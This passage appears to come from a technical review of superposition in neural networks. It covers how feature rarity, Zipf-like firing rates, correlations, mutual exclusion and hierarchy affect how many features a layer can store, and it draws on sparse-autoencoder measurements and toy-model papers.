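Rarity and unimportance have different effects. Suppose two features matter equally, but one is active on 30% of inputs and the other on 0.01%. Having them share a dimension still gives a lower loss than ignoring the rare one, because both are active on only 0.003% of inputs. But these collisions make the network miss 30% of the rare feature's appearances and only 0.01% of the common one's.

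A network can still drop a feature that is rare enough. Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, and their directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more common, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer to it, and eventually the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two pairs of opposite directions.

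False alarms probably explain this. A false alarm about a rare feature does as much harm as one about a common feature, but storing a feature helps less the more rarely it fires. When two features point in opposite directions, the ReLU removes the false alarms between them. A fifth direction in the plane must point partly along at least one of the other four, so its false alarms can't all be removed in the same way.

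### When does sharing a dimension pay?

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. The fraction is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all others and 1/2 if the feature is one of a pair pointing in opposite directions. The fractions add up to at most d, the number of dimensions. If each increase in a feature's fraction helps less than the last, loss is lowest when features share dimensions. If each increase helps more than the last, loss is lowest when some features get a whole dimension and the rest get nothing.

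They solved this problem exactly for a toy network that computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and all have the same fourth moment κ = E[xᵢ⁴], also called the kurtosis. The expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term is the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second comes from overlaps. Overlaps matter only when two features are active together. As features become rarer, they need larger values to keep the variance at 1, so κ rises and the first term outweighs the second.

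Sharing pays only if κ is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. The best solution then divides the features by importance, with a cut-off λ that depends on the number of dimensions:

- Features with vᵢ above λ get their own dimension.
- Features with vᵢ between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ share dimensions.
- Features with vᵢ below 2λ/(κ − 1) get nothing.

Sharing can be worthwhile when a feature's kurtosis, κ, exceeds 3. If the feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around 0, κ is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 60%. For an on/off feature, shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, κ is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which exceeds 3 when p is below about 21% or above 79%.

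Features can share dimensions over a wide range of importance. With 100,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, 200 active on average, and active values spread evenly around 0, κ is 900. If all features but one are equally important, the remaining feature gets its own dimension only if it is at least about 40 times as important as the others, and the network drops it only if it is less than about 9% as important.

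The same derivation works if each feature has its own κ. A rarer feature has less variance but a higher kurtosis, and the two effects nearly cancel in the condition for dropping it. Its fraction of a dimension shrinks roughly in proportion to its firing rate but doesn't reach zero. This network has only one output, so a rare feature has no read-out of its own that could produce false alarms.

Shi and colleagues caution that the threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic model and shouldn't be applied unchanged to others. Scherlis and colleagues found a similar overall pattern with other activation functions. But when they ran Elhage and colleagues' storage model with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share dimensions even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

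### A million features with Zipf frequencies

Under Zipf's law, the most common word in a language is roughly twice as common as the second and three times as common as the third. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, uses this pattern as the default for how often features fire, on the grounds that concepts in natural data follow similar power laws.

Suppose a layer has a million features, their firing rates are proportional to 1/rank, and 20 are active on average. The sum of 1/rank over a million ranks is 14.4, so the feature of rank i should have a firing rate of 1.39/i. The top feature would then have a rate of 139%, which is impossible. One fix is to make that feature always active and raise the other rates slightly, to 1.42/i:

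| Rank | Firing rate | Average number active per input |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 100% to 10% | 4.2 |
| 15–1,000 | 9.5% to 0.14% | 6.0 |
| 1,001–500,000 | 0.14% to 2.8 in a million | 8.8 |
| 500,001–1,000,000 | 2.8 to 1.4 in a million | 1.0 |

In the Zipf example, the thousand most frequent features account for half of all activity, while the rarest half million together add about one active feature per input. If all features were equally frequent, each would be active on 1 input in 50,000. About 93% of the features in the Zipf example are rarer than that.

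Vompa's bound for typical inputs holds for any fixed support, so uneven rates don't affect it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume one common rate for all features, so in their analysis uneven rates affect how far a read-out can be trusted.

With 1,500 dimensions, random feature directions and a threshold of 0.5, a normal approximation gives every inactive feature a false-alarm probability of about 7.5 in a million. If all features were equally common, 27% of all alarms would be false. If their frequencies followed Zipf's law, 0.5% of alarms would be false for the 1,000th most common feature and 84% for the rarest.

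A network could fix much of this with a separate threshold for each feature. Raising the threshold for the rarest feature to 0.68 cuts the share of false alarms to about 1 in 700 and misses only 0.3% of the feature's appearances. The capacity bound would then have to allow different thresholds, and the network would have to learn them from very few examples.

Giving common features their own dimensions can also reduce the total width. For a million features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, Vompa's formula requires 153 dimensions for each active feature. A feature with firing rate p therefore accounts for about 153p dimensions on average, so giving it its own dimension uses fewer dimensions if p is above 1/153, or 0.65%. In the Zipf example, 217 features fire more often than this. Giving each its own dimension reduces the total from 3,060 to about 2,050, if one treats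 the average number of active features as exact.

### How often do SAE latents fire?

Measured firing rates are roughly as uneven as Zipf's law predicts. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in three TopK SAEs, firing rates in the middle of the ranking fell with rank as a power law with an exponent between 1.00 and 1.20. The rarest latents fired even less often than this power law predicts.

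Part of that drop may come from the small sample of 100,000 tokens. In the Zipf example, about 82% of the rarest half million features would never appear in a sample that size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of the firing rate roughly followed a normal distribution. Such a distribution can look like a power law in the middle and fall off more steeply at the end, so the two descriptions may be compatible.

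The design of the SAE also affects how often latents fire. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three designs, each with 32 active latents. The median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens in a gradient-based SAE, 0.43% in a TopK SAE and 1.10% in an SAE trained end to end.

Researchers also tune SAEs towards the rates they expect. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, aimed for fewer than 2% of latents to fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and for about 10% not to fire at all in 100,000 tokens. For a fixed number of active latents, wider SAEs have lower firing rates because the same activity is spread over more latents. The measurements are good evidence against a single common rate, but much weaker evidence for a particular exponent.

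### Do rare concepts get a latent?

An SAE's training loss gives little weight to rare features, so the SAE may have no latent for them even if the network represents them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined latents that respond to a single token in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. About 67% corresponded to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, 28% to rarer tokens and 6% to more common ones. The paper calls the middle range a "Goldilocks zone" and suggests that very common tokens depend more on context.

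Dividing the latent counts by the number of tokens in each range gives a different pattern. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the rare group contains some 40,000 of them, the middle group 9,000 and the common group 1,000. Per token, the middle group has about ten times as many single-token latents as the rare group but only about 1.3 times as many as the common group, so the main pattern is a shortage of these latents for rare tokens.

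*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) retrieved four images for "purple underparts" from a collection of bird photographs, and none showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the concept appearing in too few images for the SAE to learn a latent for it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes SAEs specialised for particular subjects, because ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly.

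None of this shows that the network itself drops rare features. A classifier trained to detect the concept directly from the activations would be a better test than searching for a latent. If the classifier works but the SAE has no latent for the concept, the SAE missed the feature.

### How the loss falls with width

Uneven frequencies also affect how much a network gains from extra width. In the Zipf example, a layer without superposition would store only as many features as it has dimensions. With 3,000 dimensions, it would leave out an average of 8.2 of the 20 active features. Doubling the width would reduce this only to 7.3.

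In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this relationship using a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the training rule. Shrinking the feature vectors during training left the model representing only the most common features, while pushing the vectors' lengths towards 1 let it represent nearly all the features.

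When the network stored only the most common features, the loss was close to the total frequency of the features it left out. If the firing rate of the feature of rank i is proportional to 1/iᵃ and a is above 1, this loss falls as 1/dᵃ⁻¹, where d is the network's width. With a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the width, for a wide range of frequency distributions, because squared overlaps between well-spread directions average about 1/d. Raising the number of active features increased the loss roughly in proportion but didn't change the exponent.

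The loss fell faster with width when the frequency distribution was very steep. About d²/2 directions can keep their overlaps near 1/√d, and any further features have larger overlaps. The combined frequency of those further features falls as 1/d²⁽ᵃ⁻¹⁾. Liu and colleagues found that the loss exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1) across the whole range of a. The second value is larger when a exceeds 1.5, and at a = 2 doubling the width cuts the loss to a quarter.

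This rule is an observation, not a theorem. When a loss has two parts, the one that shrinks more slowly normally dominates at large widths, so the loss would follow the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training adjusts the representation so that the faster-shrinking part dominates, but they can't derive where the transition occurs.

To compare the theory with language models, they treated every token as a feature. The feature directions were the rows of the final matrix, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token. In four families of open models, the squared overlaps of these rows fell roughly as 1/d, and token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1. Under these conditions, the toy model predicts a loss that falls as 1/d. After subtracting a constant for the part of the language models' loss that doesn't depend on model size, they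 fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

The match is encouraging but doesn't identify the cause. Random directions also have squared overlaps of 1/d, so that measurement is weak evidence about how training treats common and rare features. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement must come from better processing in the additional layers. To attribute an exponent near 1 to superposition, they have to assume that the part of the loss reduced by this processing shrinks at a similar rate.

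Tokens are also a poor substitute for features. A model has a fixed list of tokens, and exactly one of them comes next. Features such as "this text is in French" aren't on that list, and many can be active at once. The firing rates of SAE latents may indicate how often features occur, and their exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 also fall in the range where the toy model predicts 1/d. But nobody has tested the steep part of the rule on a language model.

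### The loss decides which features the network serves

Even when all features are equally common and important, a network may compute only some of them. The evidence comes from a task in which 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network that computes 50 of these correctly and ignores the rest has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, scaled by how often features are active. An earlier experiment had achieved a lower loss, apparently by computing all 100 in superposition.

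Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an unintended effect of the architecture. A random embedding mixed the inputs, so the network was effectively learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M adds a little of every other feature to each target. Removing M eliminated the advantage on sparse inputs. A network already trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without M, so M wasn't merely helping training find a good solution.

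The clean task still allows sharing if the loss changes. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, networks trained with squared error learned half of the features almost perfectly and ignored the others. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times its mean, and an even split between perfect and ignored features would give a ratio of 1. When the loss raised the error to powers from 2.5 to 8 instead, the ratio was only 0.028 to 0.046, so all 100 features had nearly the same error.

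Raising errors to a higher power gives large ones more weight. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1, and under the fourth power, as much as 10,000 of them. Ignoring a feature produces large errors, while sharing neurons produces many small ones.

A geometric argument explains why sharing neurons between features doesn't reduce squared error in this task. The outputs are a linear function of 50 neurons, so they all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. If one feature is active at a time and its correct output is 1, approximating the 100 correct outputs within any such subspace gives a total squared error of at least 50, the same error as ignoring half the features. When several features are active, sharing also adds interference.

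The fourth-power solution is worse by this measure. Its average output is about 81% of the correct size, according to Shi and colleagues. By the same geometric argument, outputs of that size have an average squared error of at least 0.69 per feature, compared with 0.5 for ignoring half of the features. In the storage experiments of Elhage and colleagues, sharing can give a lower squared error than ignoring features because a final ReLU removes some of the interference.

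Neither result applies directly to language models, because they minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct next token. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may encourage superposition, because giving an unlikely token a low score requires a direction that overlaps negatively with others. They didn't test this explanation.

### A capacity bound with weights

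A capacity bound closer to training would give each feature a weight aᵢ for its importance and ask how small a layer of width d can make the total weighted error,

Σ aᵢ E[(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²],

where x̂ᵢ is the estimate of feature i. Firing rates enter through the average.

For linear read-outs and independent features, the answer follows from a standard theorem on approximating matrices. Shi and colleagues state the equal-weight case, in which m features with variance σ² leave a total error of at least (m − d)σ². With unequal weights aᵢ and variances σᵢ², the minimum error is the sum of aᵢσᵢ² over all features except the d with the largest values. The best layer gives each of those d features its own dimension and drops the rest, so it uses no superposition. In the Zipf example with equal weights, 3,000 dimensions would leave about 47% of the variance unexplained.

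Thresholds allow much better results, and Vompa's upper bound is easy to adapt to them. His proof adds the failure probabilities of all m features. Weighting each probability by aᵢ before adding replaces m with the total weight A:

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2A/δ).

If the weights fall as 1/rank from a maximum of 1, A is 14.4 instead of a million. With 20 active features and the same ε and δ as before, the sufficient width falls from 3,060 to about 1,270. But δ now limits the weighted number of failures. Under a normal approximation, a typical input would produce about 34 false alarms, nearly all for features with very small weights.

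This bound uses random directions chosen without regard to the weights, so a layer fitted to the weights and firing rates might need fewer dimensions. There appears to be no matching lower bound for thresholded read-outs. Scherlis and colleagues solve a weighted problem exactly, but only for a network whose single output is a sum of squares.

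## Features that occur together or exclude each other

Real features are rarely independent. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same texts, while a sentence in French is almost never also in German. Such patterns can raise or lower interference, depending on how the layer arranges its feature directions. A layer whose directions fit these patterns can sometimes store far more features than one arranged as if all combinations were equally likely.

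### Covariance in the interference formula

The interference in the read-out for feature i is the sum of gⱼxⱼ over all other features, where gⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ is the overlap between the two directions. Its variance across inputs is

Σ gⱼ² Var(xⱼ) + 2 Σ gⱼgₗ Cov(xⱼ, xₗ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of features j and l. Independence makes every covariance 0, which removes the second sum.

Two features that tend to occur together increase the variance if both raise the read-out or both lower it. If one raises it and the other lowers it, they partly cancel. Suppose each is active on 10% of inputs and has an overlap of size 0.2. If they are independent, they contribute 0.0072 to the variance. If they always occur together, they contribute 0.0144 when the overlaps have the same sign and nothing when the signs differ. With random directions both cases are equally likely, so the effect of co-occurrence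 on the variance averages to 0. The earlier estimate of √(k/d) therefore didn't require the features to be independent.

Interference can also carry information about feature i itself. If wᵢ has length 1, feature i already contributes its full value to its own read-out, and anything the other features add is an error. If the squared length of wᵢ is only 0.6, feature i contributes 60% of its value, and correlated features can supply the rest. Each feature j then adds a further term to the variance of the error:

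−2(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) gⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

This term reduces the error if features that occur together have a positive overlap, or if features that tend to exclude each other have a negative one. Shi and colleagues collect all these terms in one formula for the total squared error of a linear read-out, tr((M − I)Σ(M − I)ᵀ). M contains the overlaps between read-out vectors and feature directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which are assumed to have mean 0.

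With linear read-outs, the best d-dimensional layer keeps the first d principal components, the combinations of features that vary most, and loses the remaining variance. For independent features, this is the earlier rule of storing the d features with the largest variances. But if all the variation in a million features comes from only 100 combinations of them, 100 dimensions are enough to read every feature without error, even when thousands are active at once.

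When two equally common on/off features share one dimension, correlation between them can make both easier to recover. If their correlation is ρ, the best linear read-outs leave (1 − |ρ|)/2 of each feature's variance unexplained. This is half the variance for independent features and 5% when ρ is 0.9 or −0.9.

Rare features can't have a strong negative correlation, however. If two features are each active on 1% of inputs and never occur together, their correlation is only about −0.01, so linear read-outs gain almost nothing from the mutual exclusion. It helps ReLU read-outs a great deal. In the earlier example with opposite directions, they failed only when both features were active, so they never fail if the features are mutually exclusive.

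Whether two rare features should point in opposite directions or the same direction depends on q, the probability that one is active when the other is. Opposite directions with ReLU read-outs leave a fraction of about q of each feature's variance unexplained, while identical directions leave about (1 − q)/2. Opposite directions are therefore better if q is below 1/3, and identical directions are better if it is above 1/3.

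### Correlated and exclusive features in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues found similar arrangements in trained networks. In their correlated sets, a single random draw made the features either all active or all 0, but the active features had independent values between 0 and 1. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature was active at a time.

When there was enough room, the networks gave correlated features perpendicular directions. With less room they placed these features side by side, and with even less they merged them. Anticorrelated features tended to share dimensions, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

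Merging two features a and b means storing their sum and dropping their difference. When both are active, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, estimating each as half the sum gives a mean total squared error of 1/12. Storing only one feature gives an error of 1/3, and so does storing the two in opposite directions and reading them out with ReLUs. Merging therefore has the lowest error of the three, but it makes the two features indistinguishable.

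One experiment used three correlated pairs of features. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged, until the network was equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA).

In a larger network with two correlated sets of features, those within each set were almost perpendicular to each other, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. Elhage and colleagues call this a "local almost-orthogonal basis". With two sets of three features in three dimensions, training often produced an octahedron, with each feature pointing directly away from one in the other set. If only one set is active, ReLU read-outs recover all six values exactly. The average overlap between all pairs of features would therefore overstate the interference on inputs that actually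 occur.

### Words that help to reconstruct each other

Elhage and colleagues chose these correlations by hand. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) took theirs from text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out prepositions and other very common function words. Each training example covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and had one feature per word, which was 1 if the word appeared anywhere in the passage and 0 otherwise. They therefore knew every feature's true value and didn't need an SAE to estimate it.

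Prieto and colleagues trained networks of the same design as the toy models on about 1.6 million of these examples and, for comparison, networks without the final ReLU. The best network without a ReLU performs PCA, so words that occur together tend to have positive overlaps and raise each other's read-outs. If the data varied along no more than d combinations of features, and every feature were measured from its mean, the interference on each word would be exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the amount missing from the word's own contribution. They call this constructive interference.

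Real text fits this description only approximately, so some harmful interference remains. In a network with a ReLU, related words can add to a word's read-out when that word is present, while a negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false signal when the word is absent.

In a synthetic experiment with 12 "months" as features, the arrangement that networks learned depended on their number of dimensions. Each example had a position in a yearly cycle, and months near that position were more likely to be active. With fewer than six dimensions, networks with and without a ReLU arranged the months in the same circular pattern. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU network used pairs of opposite directions. With 12 dimensions, each month had its own dimension.

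Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, favours constructive interference. Storing m features along directions of length 1 requires a sum of about m, while the PCA solution in d dimensions has a sum of d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sums are 10,000 and 200. The PCA solution loses some accuracy unless the data is truly low-dimensional, but its smaller penalty can outweigh that loss.

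The Wikipedia networks showed the same effects. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800, but weight decay restored them. At a width of 1,000, the months formed a circle in calendar order, as they did when Prieto and colleagues applied PCA directly to the word data. Linear read-outs explained 98% of the variance of the month features, although no two months had perpendicular directions.

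A word's read-out can depend heavily on the other words present. When "Beatles" was the only active word, its read-out was close to 0. But in real passages the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. "Christmas" alone had a read-out of 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" and "Day" supplied much of the rest. When all 12 months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a list of months didn't produce a false positive for "Christmas".

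It's less clear how many words benefited from constructive interference. In a network of width 800, linear read-outs explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear read-out to reach that level. More than half of the vocabulary apparently didn't reach it with either. Some of the 522 may not have benefited from constructive interference, because a frequent word with almost a whole dimension to itself would also reach that level.

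Clusters don't prove that the network stored the words accurately. Words formed meaningful clusters even when the network explained less than 30% of their variance. The network represented these words near related ones but didn't store enough information to determine when each was present.

Longer passages contained more active words, but fewer principal components explained 95% of their variance, and linear read-outs reproduced more of the network's output. Features can therefore become easier to store as the number of active features, k, rises, whereas bounds for random directions always require more width as k grows.

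Prieto and colleagues didn't measure interference in a pretrained language model, so their comparison with real language models is indirect. Other researchers had found clusters of related SAE latents and circles of months or weekdays in such models, and Prieto and colleagues suggest constructive interference as an explanation. They reproduced both structures in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to identify which words had already appeared in a text. That task is close to the original reconstruction task and quite different from predicting the next word.

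Circles can also form without any correlation between features. A network that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113 arranged the numbers in circles, even though each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data. It did the addition using the sines and cosines of the corresponding angles. Accuracy was still 94% when only the directions for these values were kept, but fell to 3% when only those directions were removed. A circle of months in a language model could therefore come from words occurring together, from calculations with dates, or from both.

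### How much does mutual exclusion save?

Features that never occur together can share dimensions even if they are unrelated. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" as an example. It contrasts this kind of overlap with overlap between related features, such as days of the week, where the arrangement itself may be meaningful.

The main illustration has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. If exactly one option is active in each game, ReLU read-outs recover both choices perfectly. Rock, for example, contributes 1 to its own read-out, −1/2 to those of paper and scissors, and nothing to those of heads and tails.

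A larger example has a million features in 20 groups of 50,000, with exactly one feature active in each group. If any 20 features could be active, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of active features, and specifying one would take about 338 bits. With the groups, there are 50,000²⁰ possible sets, and specifying one takes about 312 bits. The groups rule out all but one in 43 million sets but reduce the number of bits needed by less than 8%.

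The minimum width changes just as little. Shi and colleagues describe a counting bound under which a layer whose dimensions can each take 256 distinguishable values needs at least 43 dimensions for 338 bits and 40 for 312. For random directions, the earlier calculation of a width sufficient for every allowed support now gives about 37,700 instead of 40,500. The width for one typical input stays at 3,060 because Vompa's formula doesn't depend on the number of possible supports.

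Perfect co-occurrence would have a much larger effect. If the million features came in bundles of ten that were always active together, 20 active features would be two bundles. There would be about five billion possible supports, so specifying one would take about 32 bits. A layer could give each bundle one direction, reducing the sufficient width for a typical input to about 270. But ten on/off features that always occur together are effectively one feature, so real correlations would have a smaller effect.

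Mutual exclusion helps far more if the layer's feature directions are arranged by group. Suppose each group of mutually exclusive features has its own dimensions, so that features in different groups are perpendicular. Features in the same group can overlap, but only one of them is active at a time. Each read-out then receives interference from at most one feature, so errors can't add up.

Keeping every overlap within a group below 0.5 takes at most 234 dimensions, by the same calculation as for Garg and colleagues' upper bound. All 20 groups then need about 4,700 dimensions to cover every allowed input, compared with 37,700 for random directions in the earlier calculation. The number of dimensions also grows only in proportion to k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Garg and colleagues' lower bound of nearly k² doesn't apply, because it requires accurate read-outs for combinations that the groups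 rule out.

The savings for computing are smaller. The AND of two features in the same group is always 0, so the network doesn't have to compute it. But with 20 groups, only 5% of the 500 billion pairs are in the same group. ORs within a group become easier, since the OR of features that never occur together is their sum, which a linear read-out can compute.

All of this requires the features to be exclusive inside the network as well as in the world. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that the arrangement of classes in image classifiers depended on correlations between the network's representations, rather than between the classes in the data. A photograph may show only one animal, but a classifier that gives cat and dog similar probabilities could partly activate both features.

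### Packing circuits when only one is active

Mutual exclusion can also prevent errors from building up over many layers. The earlier construction for packing small circuits into one network had growing errors even with few active circuits. If exactly one circuit is active, a different construction has no error at all. Let the network have d neurons per layer and each circuit c:

1. Divide the network's neurons into d/c blocks of c neurons. Assign each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, (i, j), which allows (d/c)² circuits.
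2. Place the circuit's input in block i, and use some extra neurons to indicate which blocks are i and j.
3. In the next layer, add a large negative bias to every block except j, so that all the others output 0. The weights from block i to block j are the first-layer weights of circuit (i, j), so block j computes that layer correctly.
4. In the following layer, send the result from block j back to block i through the circuit's second-layer weights. Keep alternating until the circuit has finished.

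With 1,000 neurons and four-neuron circuits, there are 250 blocks and room for 62,500 circuits. Together these circuits have 250,000 neurons per layer, 250 times the number of main neurons. Another 258 neurons are enough to indicate the two blocks, with 250 (one per block) for one of them and eight for a binary code for the other. Each circuit has 16 weights per layer, so together the circuits use all one million connections between the main neurons.

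The construction fails when two circuits are active. Suppose circuits (1, 2) and (3, 4) are active, so blocks 2 and 4 must both stay on. Block 2 receives the correct signal from block 1, but it also receives the contents of block 3 through the weights of circuit (3, 2), which should be inactive. This error can be as large as the signal. The indicators are also ambiguous, because circuits (1, 4) and (3, 2) would use the same four blocks.

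Exclusive groups solve this problem. If the circuits form 20 groups with exactly one active in each, every group can have its own 1,000 main neurons. The combined network then holds 1.25 million circuits and runs 20 at once without error. In general, this arrangement fits d²/(kc²) circuits, k times the earlier limit for accuracy on every input.

This calculation leaves out the work of an earlier part of the network, which has to choose which circuit to run, put its input in the right block and set the indicators. This work could be difficult if the choice depends on the meaning of a text.

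### Which bounds hold for correlated features?

Upper bounds that cover every set of active features within the sparsity cap still hold when features are correlated, but lower bounds may fail. Bounds that average over random sets of active features need a new proof if the averaging assumes that features are independent.

| Result | Assumption about supports | With correlated features |
|---|---|---|
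| Width for a typical input, Vompa | Any fixed support, chosen independently of the random directions | Holds unchanged |
| Upper bound for all inputs, Garg and colleagues | At most k active features | Holds, but may be larger than necessary |
| Lower bound for all inputs, Garg and colleagues | Every combination of k features is possible | Can fail, as with the 20 exclusive groups |
| AND of every pair, Hänni and colleagues | At most k active features | Holds, but includes ANDs that may never be needed |
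| Lower bound for computing, Adler and Shavit | The features in each tested pair can occur together | Holds for tasks that use only such pairs |
| Smallest linear error, Shi and colleagues | Uncorrelated features with equal variance | Becomes the variance outside the d largest principal components |
| Thresholds on random inputs, Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Independent features with equal firing rates | Their proof doesn't cover it |
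| Critical widths for ANDs, Li and colleagues | k features chosen uniformly at random | They leave it as an open problem |

Results about which arrangement has the lowest loss often assume that features are independent too. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), for example, concludes that a layer without superposition never has the lowest loss when features are rarely active. Its derivation assumes that features are independent and all have the same firing rate.

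Vompa's guarantee holds for any correlation between features, but it doesn't cover directions that training has fitted to the data. Suppose 20 active features each have an overlap of size 0.05 with an inactive one. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.22. But if the inactive feature usually occurs with these 20, training may make all the overlaps positive. The interference would then be 1, as large as the signal from an active feature. A negative bias can prevent this false positive, but it also weakens the read-out when the feature occurs without the other 20.

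## Features nested inside other features

A text about a poodle is also about a dog, a mammal and an animal. One feature is nested inside another if it can be active only when the other is, so "poodle" is a child of its parent "dog". This is an extreme form of co-activation, but the parent can be active without the child, so their correlation can still be weak. If "dog" is active on 1% of inputs and "poodle" on 0.01%, their correlation is only about 0.1.

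### Do ancestors count as active features?

Suppose an input activates five specific features, each at the fourth level of a hierarchy, as "poodle" is below "animal", "mammal" and "dog". The number of active features, k, is 5 without their ancestors. Counting the ancestors raises k to 20 if the five chains are separate, or to 8 if all five features are breeds of dog. With a million features and the same tolerances as before, Vompa's formula for a typical input gives about 760 dimensions for k = 5 and 3,060 for k = 20. A guarantee on every input requires a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k², so raising k from 5 to 20 increases it about sixteenfold.

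Adler and Shavit's exact construction allows only two active features, so it fails on an input with a single poodle, which activates the features for poodle, dog and animal. Their lower bound still holds, because the counting argument also works for ANDs of specific features whose ancestors are also active.

When one feature implies another, their AND is trivial. "Poodle AND dog" is the same as "poodle", so a network that already stores "poodle" has nothing more to compute. In a four-level hierarchy, each feature has at most three ancestors, so at most 3 million of the 500 billion pairs among a million features are nested. Nested pairs are a larger share of the pairs active on a given input. If five separate four-feature chains are active, 30 of the 190 active pairs are nested.

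### Does a network store the hierarchy?

WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, puts poodles under dogs, but a network could represent both concepts without giving them related directions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that the vector for a child concept is the vector for its parent plus a perpendicular offset.

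The argument concerns the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final activations and that token's output vector.

1. Adding an "animal" vector to the activations should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word.
2. All animal words must therefore gain the same score, so their output vectors all reach equally far along the "animal" vector. Other words should gain nothing.
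3. Mammal words are animal words, so the "mammal" vector reaches as far along the "animal" vector as that vector itself does. The offset from "animal" to "mammal" then has no component along "animal".

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They first whitened the output vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words' projections onto that vector were about as large as the theory predicts, while those of random words were near 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the offset from it to its child's vector was also close to 0.

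Adding the vector for the contrast between plants and animals raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.1. It changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2, and a change of that size shifts a pair's odds about threefold. The change depends only on the output vectors, so this is another measurement of the same geometry, not a separate test of the model's behavior.

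An online critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports similar plots for nonsense categories and for random, untrained output vectors. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose six tokens have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a category's vector is the average of any three of them. That average has a squared length of 1/3, and its inner product with each of the three vectors is also 1/3. The difference between any member's vector and the category's vector is therefore perpendicular to the category's vector, whatever the tokens mean.

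Park and colleagues replied with stricter controls. When a random category took the parent's place, the cosine was far from 0, as expected, since two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Shuffling the output vectors among the words preserved the orthogonality, because a child's words were still a subset of its parent's. But when they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, the shuffled vectors gave a cosine of about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0. Averages of perpendicular token vectors should give between −0.19 and −0.24 if the parent has two or three times as many words as the child.

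This is good evidence that words in a category share a common component, but weaker evidence that the offsets from a parent to its children are exactly orthogonal to the parent. If a parent's vector is the average over its words, the offsets average to zero when each child is weighted by its number of words, and so do their components along the parent. A cosine near 0 for a typical child is therefore partly a result of the averaging. The stronger claim is that each child's offset is orthogonal to the parent.

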